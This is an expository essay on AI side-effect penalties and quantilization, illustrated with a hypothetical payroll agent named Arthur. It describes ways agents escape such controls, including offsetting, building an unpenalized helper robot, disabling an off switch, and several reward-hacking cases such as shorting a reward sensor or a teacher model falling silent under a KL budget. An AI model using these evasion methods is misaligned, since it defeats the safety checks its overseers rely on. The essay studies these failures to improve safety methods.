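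Some small actions have large effects by accident. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and this decides the result. They count the breakfast as low impact because the AI could not predict whom the apricots would help, and so saw each candidate's chances as the same either way.

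This is a good answer to the worry that effects spread without limit, but the penalty now covers only changes that the AI can predict. The AI therefore has to foresee the harm, although the overseer no longer does. If Arthur, the AI in the payroll case, has no idea that the configuration change damages the backups, his estimate of the chance of losing them is the same whether he acts or not, so the damage adds nothing to his penalty.

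Choosing μ is also hard. The designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then do something dangerous at the next one. There may be no safe value, because news that an AI had acted could affect economic policy and the future development of AI, and any action would then count as a large impact.

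### Counting the states still within reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) introduced a measure of side effects that can be tested on simple agents. Each agent earns its ordinary reward minus β·d, where d is the distance between the current state and a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Researchers who design low-impact measures want an agent crossing a room to walk around a vase, but they want an agent making an omelette to break the eggs. Breaking either is irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would also prevent the agent from making the omelette. With a penalty for irreversible changes instead, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the second or two saved by walking through the vase is not worth the penalty.

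One could measure d by asking whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But if it can't, the penalty is already at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the world could be in:

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. The quantity reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, shrinks with the number of steps the agent needs to get there, and is 0 if it never can. This measure, called relative reachability, averages the loss of reachability and ignores any gains. In the simplest version, where a state is either reachable or not, an action that puts three of ten states permanently out of reach has d = 0.3.

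The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square and learns by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. They tuned β separately for each penalty, averaged the results over 20 runs, and scaled the scores so that the best possible result scores 1 and the behaviour they wanted to prevent scores 0.

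The most obvious baseline is **the starting state**. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent scored 0, because it removed the sushi to stop the customer from eating it. It did this because an eaten dish can't be restored, and this baseline penalizes the agent even for changes that other people make.

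**The inaction baseline** is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent does not interfere. But this baseline causes a different problem in the vase world, where the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is whole. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and the standard version of relative reachability scored 0.

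**The stepwise inaction baseline** is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes an unbroken vase, so putting it back would count as a new change. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in both worlds. It also passed a third test, in which the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. To catch delayed harm, the calculation has to include future steps, because a vase placed on the belt doesn't break until a few steps later.

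Measuring an action's side effects against doing nothing can fail when doing nothing is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Their exact measure also requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is infeasible for anything much larger than a small grid.

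### The patient who is cured and dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gives a grimmer example of offsetting. An AI told to cure a patient's cancer and otherwise change as little as possible might make sure the patient dies after the cure, because a survivor would go on affecting the world for years. He also imagines an AI that freezes the whole universe in whatever state has the lowest impact under its definition.

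The stepwise baseline handles the patient the same way as the vase, because killing the patient after the cure counts as a new and large impact. But it does this by ignoring everything the agent did earlier, and sometimes the agent should undo its own work. Suppose Arthur stops the payroll database to repair it. Doing nothing at the next step would leave the database off, so restarting it counts as a change and Arthur is penalized.

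Yudkowsky would like the AI to avoid all effects except those that come with almost any ordinary way of doing the task. The patient's later life follows from any successful cure, so the AI would have no reason to prevent it. This seems to be the right idea, and it would also allow the omelette without a careful choice of β. But nobody has yet turned his description into a formula. Yudkowsky thinks the idea is much harder to express in mathematics than in words, particularly when the AI is learning its own model of a complicated world and nobody knows in advance what concepts that model will contain.

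### Keeping other goals attainable

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures side effects by how much they change the agent's ability to pursue different goals, rather than its ability to reach different states. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and damaging a machine interferes with everything people could have made with it. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the one its designers wanted, even if they never managed to write it down.

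Besides its task, the agent has a set of n other goals. It never has to achieve them, but it pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could. In the simpler form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the reward for taking action a in state s is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of goal i the agent could achieve if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is λ times the mean change in these values compared with doing nothing at this step. The 2019 version also divides by the total value of the other goals after doing nothing, so the units don't matter.

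The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in its ability to pursue goals as well as for losses. Nobody minds if an AI becomes better at useful things, but a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue nearly every goal.

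The 2019 experiments used five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a worker. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, but it never saw that deduction. An agent with no penalty failed three of the five tests. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses, failed the off-switch and vase tests. AUP got the best outcome in all five when the agent had a perfect model of its grid. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead.

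The other goals were random. They gave points for arbitrary situations and had nothing to do with crates or vases, yet five of them were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues conclude that very different goals tend to depend on the same things. This is encouraging because it suggests that designers may not have to foresee a harm to guard against it.

The agent never reached the goal square when λ was above 1. Reaching it ended the round and made every other goal unattainable, which was the largest side effect available. With the 2019 scaling, the penalty for this was exactly λ, while the reward for reaching the square was 1.

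### From small grids to SafeLife

A grid with a few dozen states is a weak test. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley offered a harder one in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can develop in chaotic ways. SafeLife adds an agent that can create and destroy cells. Its levels have billions of possible states, and the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

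Turner and colleagues rewarded agents for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells, but the reward ignored the green patterns also on the grid. They scored side effects by how much the final green cells differed from those that would have been there without the agent. The AUP agent had one other goal, which came from a small network that compressed pictures of the game into a single number. The table compares it with an agent trained the same way but without a penalty.

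| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting grid, often protected the green cells at least as well when little else was moving. But agents given this penalty earned less reward, and usually none where new cells appeared at random.

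These are good results, given that nobody had told the AUP agent that green cells mattered. Adding goals had reduced side effects in the earlier grid worlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, and the researchers did not know why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They advise developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

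### The payroll database with AUP

Suppose the company gives Arthur two other goals: running its old reporting software, and connecting new software to the database. If Arthur does nothing, each is worth 10. With the simpler formula and λ = 5, his options come out like this:

| Option | Visible value | Value of the two other goals | Mean change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 40 | 10 and 9.5 | 0.25 | 38.75 |
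| Rebuild the index | 70 | 10.5 and 9.5 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| Configuration change | 90 | 10 and 9 | 0.5 | 87.5 |
| Migration | 80 | 4 and 16 | 6 | 50 |

Arthur makes the configuration change, the one action that nobody understands. Neither of the other goals depends on the backups, so he isn't penalized for losing them. The migration, which staff can follow line by line, loses 30 points, half for making the old software harder to run and half for making the new software easier to connect, which is an improvement.

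A heavier penalty doesn't help, because the configuration change and the index have the same mean change. The configuration change stays 20 points ahead whatever λ is, and it remains the best option until λ reaches 180. Above that, every option scores below zero and Arthur does nothing. No value of λ makes him do something both useful and safe, which is the situation Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

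If somebody does think of the backups, they can add a third goal, restoring lost data, worth 10 normally and 0 after the configuration change. At λ = 5 the configuration change now scores about 71.7, still ahead of the index at 68.3. The index scores highest only if λ is above 6, and the migration never does. Arthur also has to know that the change affects the backups. Otherwise he will still estimate the third goal at 10.

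Using random goals might have exposed the problem, as it did in SafeLife. But many goals depend on how the SafeLife grid looks, and destroying a green pattern changes it immediately and visibly, whereas a failed backup affects almost nothing until the company needs it.

### Penalties for language-model agents

AUP doesn't carry over directly to today's language-model agents, because nobody can calculate how well such an agent could pursue every other goal after each command it types. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's formula but replaces that calculation with scores that weaker models give each proposed action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or referring the decision to somebody else.

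The system also raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after harmless ones, so that over time the rate of harm settles at or below a target the user chooses. Overman and Bayati prove that this limit holds for any sequence of situations, provided the baseline action is always harmless and the system receives feedback on harm after each step.

The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for concerns such as honesty and fairness. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, the penalty reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and left the average reward about the same (54.0 without it, 55.5 with it). A stricter target reduced violations to 6.2% but also lowered the reward to 39.5. In a separate test, the method also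 restrained a coding agent that had secret instructions to plant security flaws, though the agent solved fewer problems as a result.

This is a useful control, but it now measures how differently the weaker models rate an action and its baseline, rather than how much the world changes. If they detect nothing unusual in the configuration change, the penalty is close to zero. Because payroll runs faster and nobody discovers the damage, λ goes down. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that limiting the long-run rate of harm is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

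*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another. Some of these favours damage the work of a team that isn't there to object. Penalising favours that harmed the absent team reduced harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. An automatic check that told agents about errors their earlier edits had caused seemed instead to help them keep granting favours in safer ways. In both cases the experimenters already knew which harm to look for.

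Current software uses simpler versions of reachability. As *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory. A separate guard called POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Such a guard would probably stop an agent from deleting the payroll records. It might well allow the configuration change, because anyone can change a setting back, even though the backups that failed in the meantime would still be missing.

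### Helpers that escape the penalty

The penalties so far depend on what the agent itself does or could do. In February 2020, Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* described a way around such penalties. A robot on a grid earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The robot builds a second robot from nearby spare parts and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever the first robot wants done.

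While the first robot is building and starting the helper, it could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it receives no penalty. It then stands still. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so the robot still receives no penalty, whatever the helper does.

An obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as well as the robot's own, but the measure would then have to define a helper. Armstrong compares a machine with a fixed program to a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither could have gone anywhere else, so it is hard to write a formula that penalizes the robot for what the machine might have done but not for what the boulder might have done.

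Other baselines do better. If the calculation looks ahead on the assumption that the first robot stays idle, the helper has to preserve that robot's ability to reach the red button, because the robot really is idle and the helper can't distinguish the forecast from what actually happens. With the full inaction baseline, the helper can gain the power to change things but has to avoid making changes that the measure would detect. This still restricts the helper, but less than AUP intends.

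Armstrong argues that the helper trick could still work for a real agent, which would have to build its helper without disturbing dozens of other goals instead of the single one in his grid. The agent doesn't need to bring the penalty down to zero, because building the helper only has to incur a smaller penalty than doing the job itself. An agent more capable than a human would also have more tricks to choose from than the ones Armstrong found. Some tricks don't need a helper. A robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without a penalty, since it could no longer turn towards the button.

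How much this matters depends on the agent. The SafeLife agents had no way to build helpers, and an AI office assistant with modest abilities might never think of it. But a program on a company's servers needs very little skill to build a helper, since it can easily write a script and schedule it to run later. The trick is more likely in more capable systems, and Armstrong and Levinstein had very capable ones in mind. In an *Appendix* to his posts on helpers, Armstrong also writes that his own earlier proposals worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to produce anything useful.

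### When the task itself is large

A low-impact AI is of little use for tasks that require a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid headed for Earth that must be deflected with a laser. An AI that has to leave the world as it was won't aim the laser. They suggest using two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and has to keep her impact low only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no vertical coordinate, so Alice's answer changes nothing and she is free to give it. Bob calculates the vertical coordinate under the same rule, with Alice off. Together they deflect the asteroid, and neither has a reason to hide anything else in the coordinates.

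This scheme works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on, and if people know exactly which large effect they want and can divide it into harmless halves. A simpler alternative is to exempt the AI's answer from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the answer can then be dangerous, so somebody has to judge it by other means.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) argues that an AI should keep its options open if it will learn its true goal only later. He compares it to an empty restaurant, which should prepare for a range of orders because it doesn't know what the first customer will want. He shows that such an AI does best by balancing reward now against its ability to serve many goals once it learns the right one. On this account, the case for caution gets weaker as people make clearer what they want. But AUP penalises the payroll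 migration just as heavily when the payroll staff have gone through it and asked for it as when they haven't.

So in ordinary work, the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether the overseer understands it. The index and the configuration change are equally small by the AUP measure, but the overseer understands only one of them. The migration is twelve times larger than either, and it is the best option. Size is a better guide to catastrophes. An AI taking over a country's power stations would disturb thousands of readings and goals at once, including many that nobody had chosen with power stations in mind. A penalty could discourage that plan even if nobody had thought of it, as long as the AI could predict the disturbance and had not found a way to hand the work to a helper. Turner says that his thesis offers no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

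Penalizing side effects makes an AI less capable mainly when the useful action is a large change. If the company removed the configuration change from Arthur's list, he would rebuild the index, which scores 10 points less than the migration. If the task were to develop a new vaccine or redesign a power grid, the penalty could remove most of the value of having the AI. Developers can exempt a particular large change from the penalty, but somebody first has to understand its effects to decide that they are acceptable.

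## Quantilization: choosing among actions people would take

A low-impact penalty lets Arthur, the AI in the payroll case, make the configuration change because the change is small, even though only one administrator in twenty would make it. Another restriction limits how much more often the AI takes an action than people do. Even without knowing that the change damages the backups, the overseer knows that companies mostly survive the decisions of ordinary administrators.

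Quantilization is a compromise between Wei Dai's wish to hold an AI to the same standard as people and Christiano's fear of powerful searches. It allows a small amount of search on top of human choices and quantifies that amount.

### Keeping the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that trusted people would choose each available action. The agent, called a quantilizer, ranks the actions by score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often people would choose it. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes its score.

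Suppose Arthur uses q = 0.5. The configuration change (5% of administrators), the migration (10%) and the index (35%) make up exactly half the distribution, so he keeps those three and never restarts the database. Their probabilities double to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average visible value is 0.1 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 74, and the average hidden cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the average net value is 64.

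The doubling is the basis of Taylor's guarantee. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q and gives the others zero. If the cut-off falls partway through an action, it keeps only part of that action's probability. So Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

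Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the people it imitates, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the costs are or which actions carry them. The administrators' expected hidden cost is 5, so the limit at q = 0.5 is 10. Arthur's expected hidden cost is exactly 10 because the only harmful option is among those he keeps.

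Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee scores higher. The guarantee has to hold no matter which actions carry the hidden cost. If a rule gave one action more than 1/q times its base probability, and that action carried all the hidden cost, the rule would break the limit. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability within that cap. At q = 0.5, the caps are 0.1 for the configuration change, 0.2 for the migration and 0.7 for the index. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under these caps by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

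The table shows how Arthur does with different values of q. The last column uses a hidden cost of 500 instead of 100.

| Fraction q | Visible value | Hidden cost | Value after hidden cost | The same, if the hidden cost is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating the administrators) | 57 | 5 | 52 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 10 | 64 | 24 |
| 0.15 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 50 | −83.3 |
| 0.05 (always the configuration change) | 90 | 100 | −10 | −410 |

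With the original numbers, q = 0.5 is the best setting. Once the hidden cost passes 340, imitation does better. The designer has to choose q without knowing which situation applies.

### When the guarantee is worth having

Quantilization is only one way to combine human examples with a score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares it with pure imitation and pure maximization. Carey splits an action's true value into U, the score the designers wrote down, and I, everything they left out. He assumes that the average of I over the human examples is at least −k, because teachers who forget to mention something in their instructions must still show it in their behaviour.

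Which method has the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the left-out part can be. If it can be very bad but never good, quantilization is best, and the agent loses at most k/q from its expected score. If it can be very good but only moderately bad, either maximization or imitation has a better guarantee. If it can be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

A quantilizer may lose hidden benefits while keeping the hidden harms. Suppose the configuration change does a hidden harm of 500, and each restart clears a fault, a hidden benefit of 50. Across the administrators the two cancel out, because 5% make the change and half restart, so each effect averages 25. A quantilizer at q = 0.5 doubles the average harm and never restarts anything, so it gets 24, while imitation gets 57. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend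 to turn out very well or very badly.

Carey also ran experiments with three games, in which the agent's reward was a poor substitute for what he wanted:

| Game | What Carey wanted | What he rewarded | What an agent trained on the reward did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish line quickly | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper (a simulated robot) | Stay up and move forward | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
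| Video Pinball | A high score without trapping the ball | A high score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build the quantilizers, he trained neural networks to copy the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games. The quantilizers beat the reward-trained agents in all three games, but so did networks trained to copy all the recordings. Quantilization clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee.

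This is modest support, because the theory assumes that the agent samples exactly from the right distribution, whereas Carey's networks had to learn it from examples. The top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper recordings is fewer than 40 recordings.

### When the reward signal is faulty

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An ordinary learning agent would stay in the shower. A quantilizing agent tries every situation, lists those in which it observed a high reward, picks one at random and stays there. If the shower is the only faulty place and there are many good ones, it will probably pick a good one.

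Rewards in their model run from 0 to 1. If a fraction f of the states is faulty, the right threshold for "high" keeps the agent's long-run average reward within 1 − (1 − √f)² of the best possible. For f = 0.1%, that is about 0.06. The proof assumes the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, so that, for instance, at least half of the states are worth at least half the maximum.

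Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one faulty tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The goal tiles were worth 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
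| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agents did far better on average, though their results varied a great deal from run to run.

These agents sampled from all high-reward states equally, regardless of what people would do, so they were safe only if good states outnumbered faulty ones. Sampling from high-reward *plans* can be worse. If a single faulty state is easy to reach by many routes, most of the high-reward plans may lead there. A human base distribution avoids this problem. Arthur might find fifty variants of the configuration change and only one migration, but if 5% of administrators would choose any of the variants, the fifty together still make up only 5% of the base distribution.

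### Common but not understood

People often copy one another, so some of the administrators who make the configuration change may have found it on a web forum without knowing why it works. Suppose the tip spreads until 30% of administrators use it, up from 5%, and the new users would all once have restarted the database. Nobody understands the change any better, but a quantilizer at q = 0.5 now picks it 60% of the time. The quantilizer's value after hidden costs falls from 64 to 24. The guarantee still holds because it is relative to the administrators' own expected hidden cost, which has risen from 5 to 30.

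Quantilization can just as easily make the opposite mistake and pass over actions the overseer understands, because it uses how often people take an action as a stand-in for understanding. Staff can follow the migration line by line, but Arthur picks it only one time in five because few administrators would bother with it. He would never pick a method that no administrator would think of, even if the overseer could check every step.

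Quantilization does protect against some dangers that nobody has foreseen. For example, an agent with a limited goal might build an unrestricted maximizer to do the job, much as Armstrong's robot built a helper to escape AUP's penalty. MIRI argues that people rarely do this, so a quantilizer rarely will. If one administrator in 10,000 would leave an unsupervised program in charge of the database, the chance that Arthur would do so at q = 0.5 is at most 2 in 10,000 per decision.

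Designers still have to decide whose choices to model. A very accurate model of one administrator on one morning might predict a restart with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing else to choose. Designers could widen the distribution by asking more people, or by varying the order of the options and the wording of the request. But administrators also answer differently when they are tired or distracted, and those answers shouldn't become part of the standard for good behaviour.

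### Small steps that add up

The guarantee covers a single decision. If an agent makes n decisions and quantilizes each one separately, a particular sequence can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it would be if people chose every step. At q = 0.5, ten decisions can make a sequence 1,024 times as likely.

Suppose the company keeps backups on three servers and loses data only if all three fail. If administrators decide about each server independently, they make the configuration change on all three in one case out of 8,000. Arthur doubles the probability for each server, which is within the cap, so he changes all three in one case out of 1,000, eight times as often as the administrators.

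A cap on each step can also miss a harmful pattern. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and people would do either with equal probability. At q = 0.5, the cap lets each trade have up to twice its base probability of one half, so it rules nothing out. If another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as software, the program could write malicious code one trade at a time. A quantilizer that chose each trade independently would be very unlikely to do this, but not because of the cap on individual trades.

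One solution is to quantilize whole plans, which keeps the total hidden harm to at most 1/q times the human level. The agent can then be only slightly selective per step, on average. With q = 0.5, for example, it can choose only from the better half of complete ten-step plans, which is a much smaller improvement than choosing from the better half at every step.

Alternatively, designers can assume that the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps. Quantilizing each step separately then keeps the total within a factor of 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops this idea for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward, and gives an algorithm that runs in reasonable time even for large problems. But the assumption fails for the three servers, where one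 or two configuration changes do no harm and the third loses the data.

### Counting bits

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of plans has about as much choice as a maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. In a list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q belongs to that top fraction. At q = 1/8, an agent could expect to find one among the first eight or so, and choosing one of eight plans takes three bits. At q = 0.01 the figure is about 6.6 bits, and at one in a million it is about 20.

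One critic concluded from this that quantilization is no better than restricting an AI to very short outputs, which MIRI's researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory. The comparison is a useful measure of how much the agent searches, but it is weaker as an objection because it assumes a base distribution in which every plan with a short description is fairly common. A maximizer limited to 100 bits of output could type a short command that does something terrible, whereas a quantilizer won't type that command, whatever q is, if no trusted person ever would.

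This reply depends on the base distribution giving such commands zero probability. It works if the distribution records what trusted people really do, but it may not if the distribution comes from a model that predicts what they do, and modern language models begin as such models.

### Language models that stay near a base model

Developers train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Without some restraint, a higher reward may not mean better behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that optimizing the reward directly reliably raised the score the agents could see, but did not improve their hidden safety performance and could make it worse.

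The usual measure of distance from the base model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

Here p(a) is the base model's probability for action a, and π(a) is the trained model's. The divergence is roughly how much evidence an action gives, on average, that the trained model chose it rather than the base model. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q), which is one bit at q = 0.5.

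A KL penalty gives weaker protection than a quantilizer, because it limits how far the action probabilities shift on average, not how far each one can rise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. That policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 20, Arthur would make the configuration change about 18% of the time, 3.6 times as often as the administrators, even though the total divergence is only about half a bit. His visible value would be 71 and his hidden cost 18, both worse than the quantilizer's 74 and 10.

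The difference grows when the reward is badly wrong. Suppose the configuration change appeared to be worth 200 instead of 90. The quantilizer would still pick it 10% of the time, because the ranking is the same. The agent with the KL penalty would pick it 98% of the time.

How much this matters depends on how often a reward contains enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. If large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty produces more useful behaviour. Large errors seemed rare enough in the reward models they measured, but they warn that this may not be true of future sources of reward.

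Even a strict limit may not be enough if the base model is a poor guide to what people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that training a model to predict people makes it give a reasonable probability to what they do, but doesn't force it to give zero probability to what they never do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule much out, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this.

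The proof concerns an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours those with short descriptions. For any such hypothesis, there is another that adds "but after event E, do whatever earns the most reward". If E has never happened, past behaviour fits both equally well. If the addition takes Δ bits to write down, the predictor must give the altered hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. An agent can therefore wait for E and pursue nearly the maximum reward from then on, while diverging from the predictor by a total of about Δ bits.

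For Arthur, E might be the first payroll with more than 10,000 employees. This is easy to describe, so Δ may be small. More data about administrators helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe limit extremely slowly. The argument about bits was weak when the base distribution described real people, but it is strong here because the predictor gives every simple plan some probability.

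Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate program rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. With 10 nats, the teacher was often silent. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model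 to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89%.

Most of the divergence came when the teacher first switched to silence. Staying silent added almost none, because a model that has just seen several empty lines predicts another. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget contained silence at least as often as shorter ones, even though their divergence per word was lower. So a limit that looks strict at each step can allow a large change over a whole task, as with separate quantilization.

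The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can easily push a predictive model to behave in simple ways that people rarely would. It doesn't test the claim that the plans with the highest rewards are simple, and no one could run the idealized predictor in the proof.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base model, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis about people. The agent can ask a person for help when it has no acceptable action. With high probability, a limit on KL divergence from this model is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the real people. But nobody yet knows how to compute a practical version.

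*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) comes closer to a quantilizer's cap on individual actions. It caps the probability an optimized model gives each action at β times the probability under a known safe model, where β now denotes this multiple. It then rescales the probabilities, which can push an action above the cap again, so the cap alone doesn't give Taylor's guarantee. Instead, the method limits risk by choosing β using data with measured risks, and it goes back to the safe model if no higher β keeps the risk acceptable. If the company's data don't include failed backups, this procedure won't detect them.

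The closest thing to quantilization in common use is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A reply can be chosen only if it is among the N, so its probability rises by at most a factor of N, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If Arthur drew two options and took the better one, he would make the configuration change 9.75% of the time, just under the cap. His visible value would be about 66, compared with 74 for quantilization.

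Best-of-N is still open to reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this happens when the reward model is accurate only for typical replies, and recommends a penalty for unusual ones. Best-of-N also needs more samples as q shrinks, and would take about a million per decision for a q of one in a million. Training a model to quantilize without so much sampling would take less compute, but a researcher in a discussion published by Forethought says that how to do this is an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

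### What a small 1/q costs

Suppose people would cause a disaster in one task out of a million, and a company is willing to accept one in 100,000. Then 1/q can be at most 10, and the AI performs like a person on the best tenth of their attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, its average score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the human average. Raising 1/q to 100 would increase that to about 2.67, but the limit on expected harm would be ten times higher.

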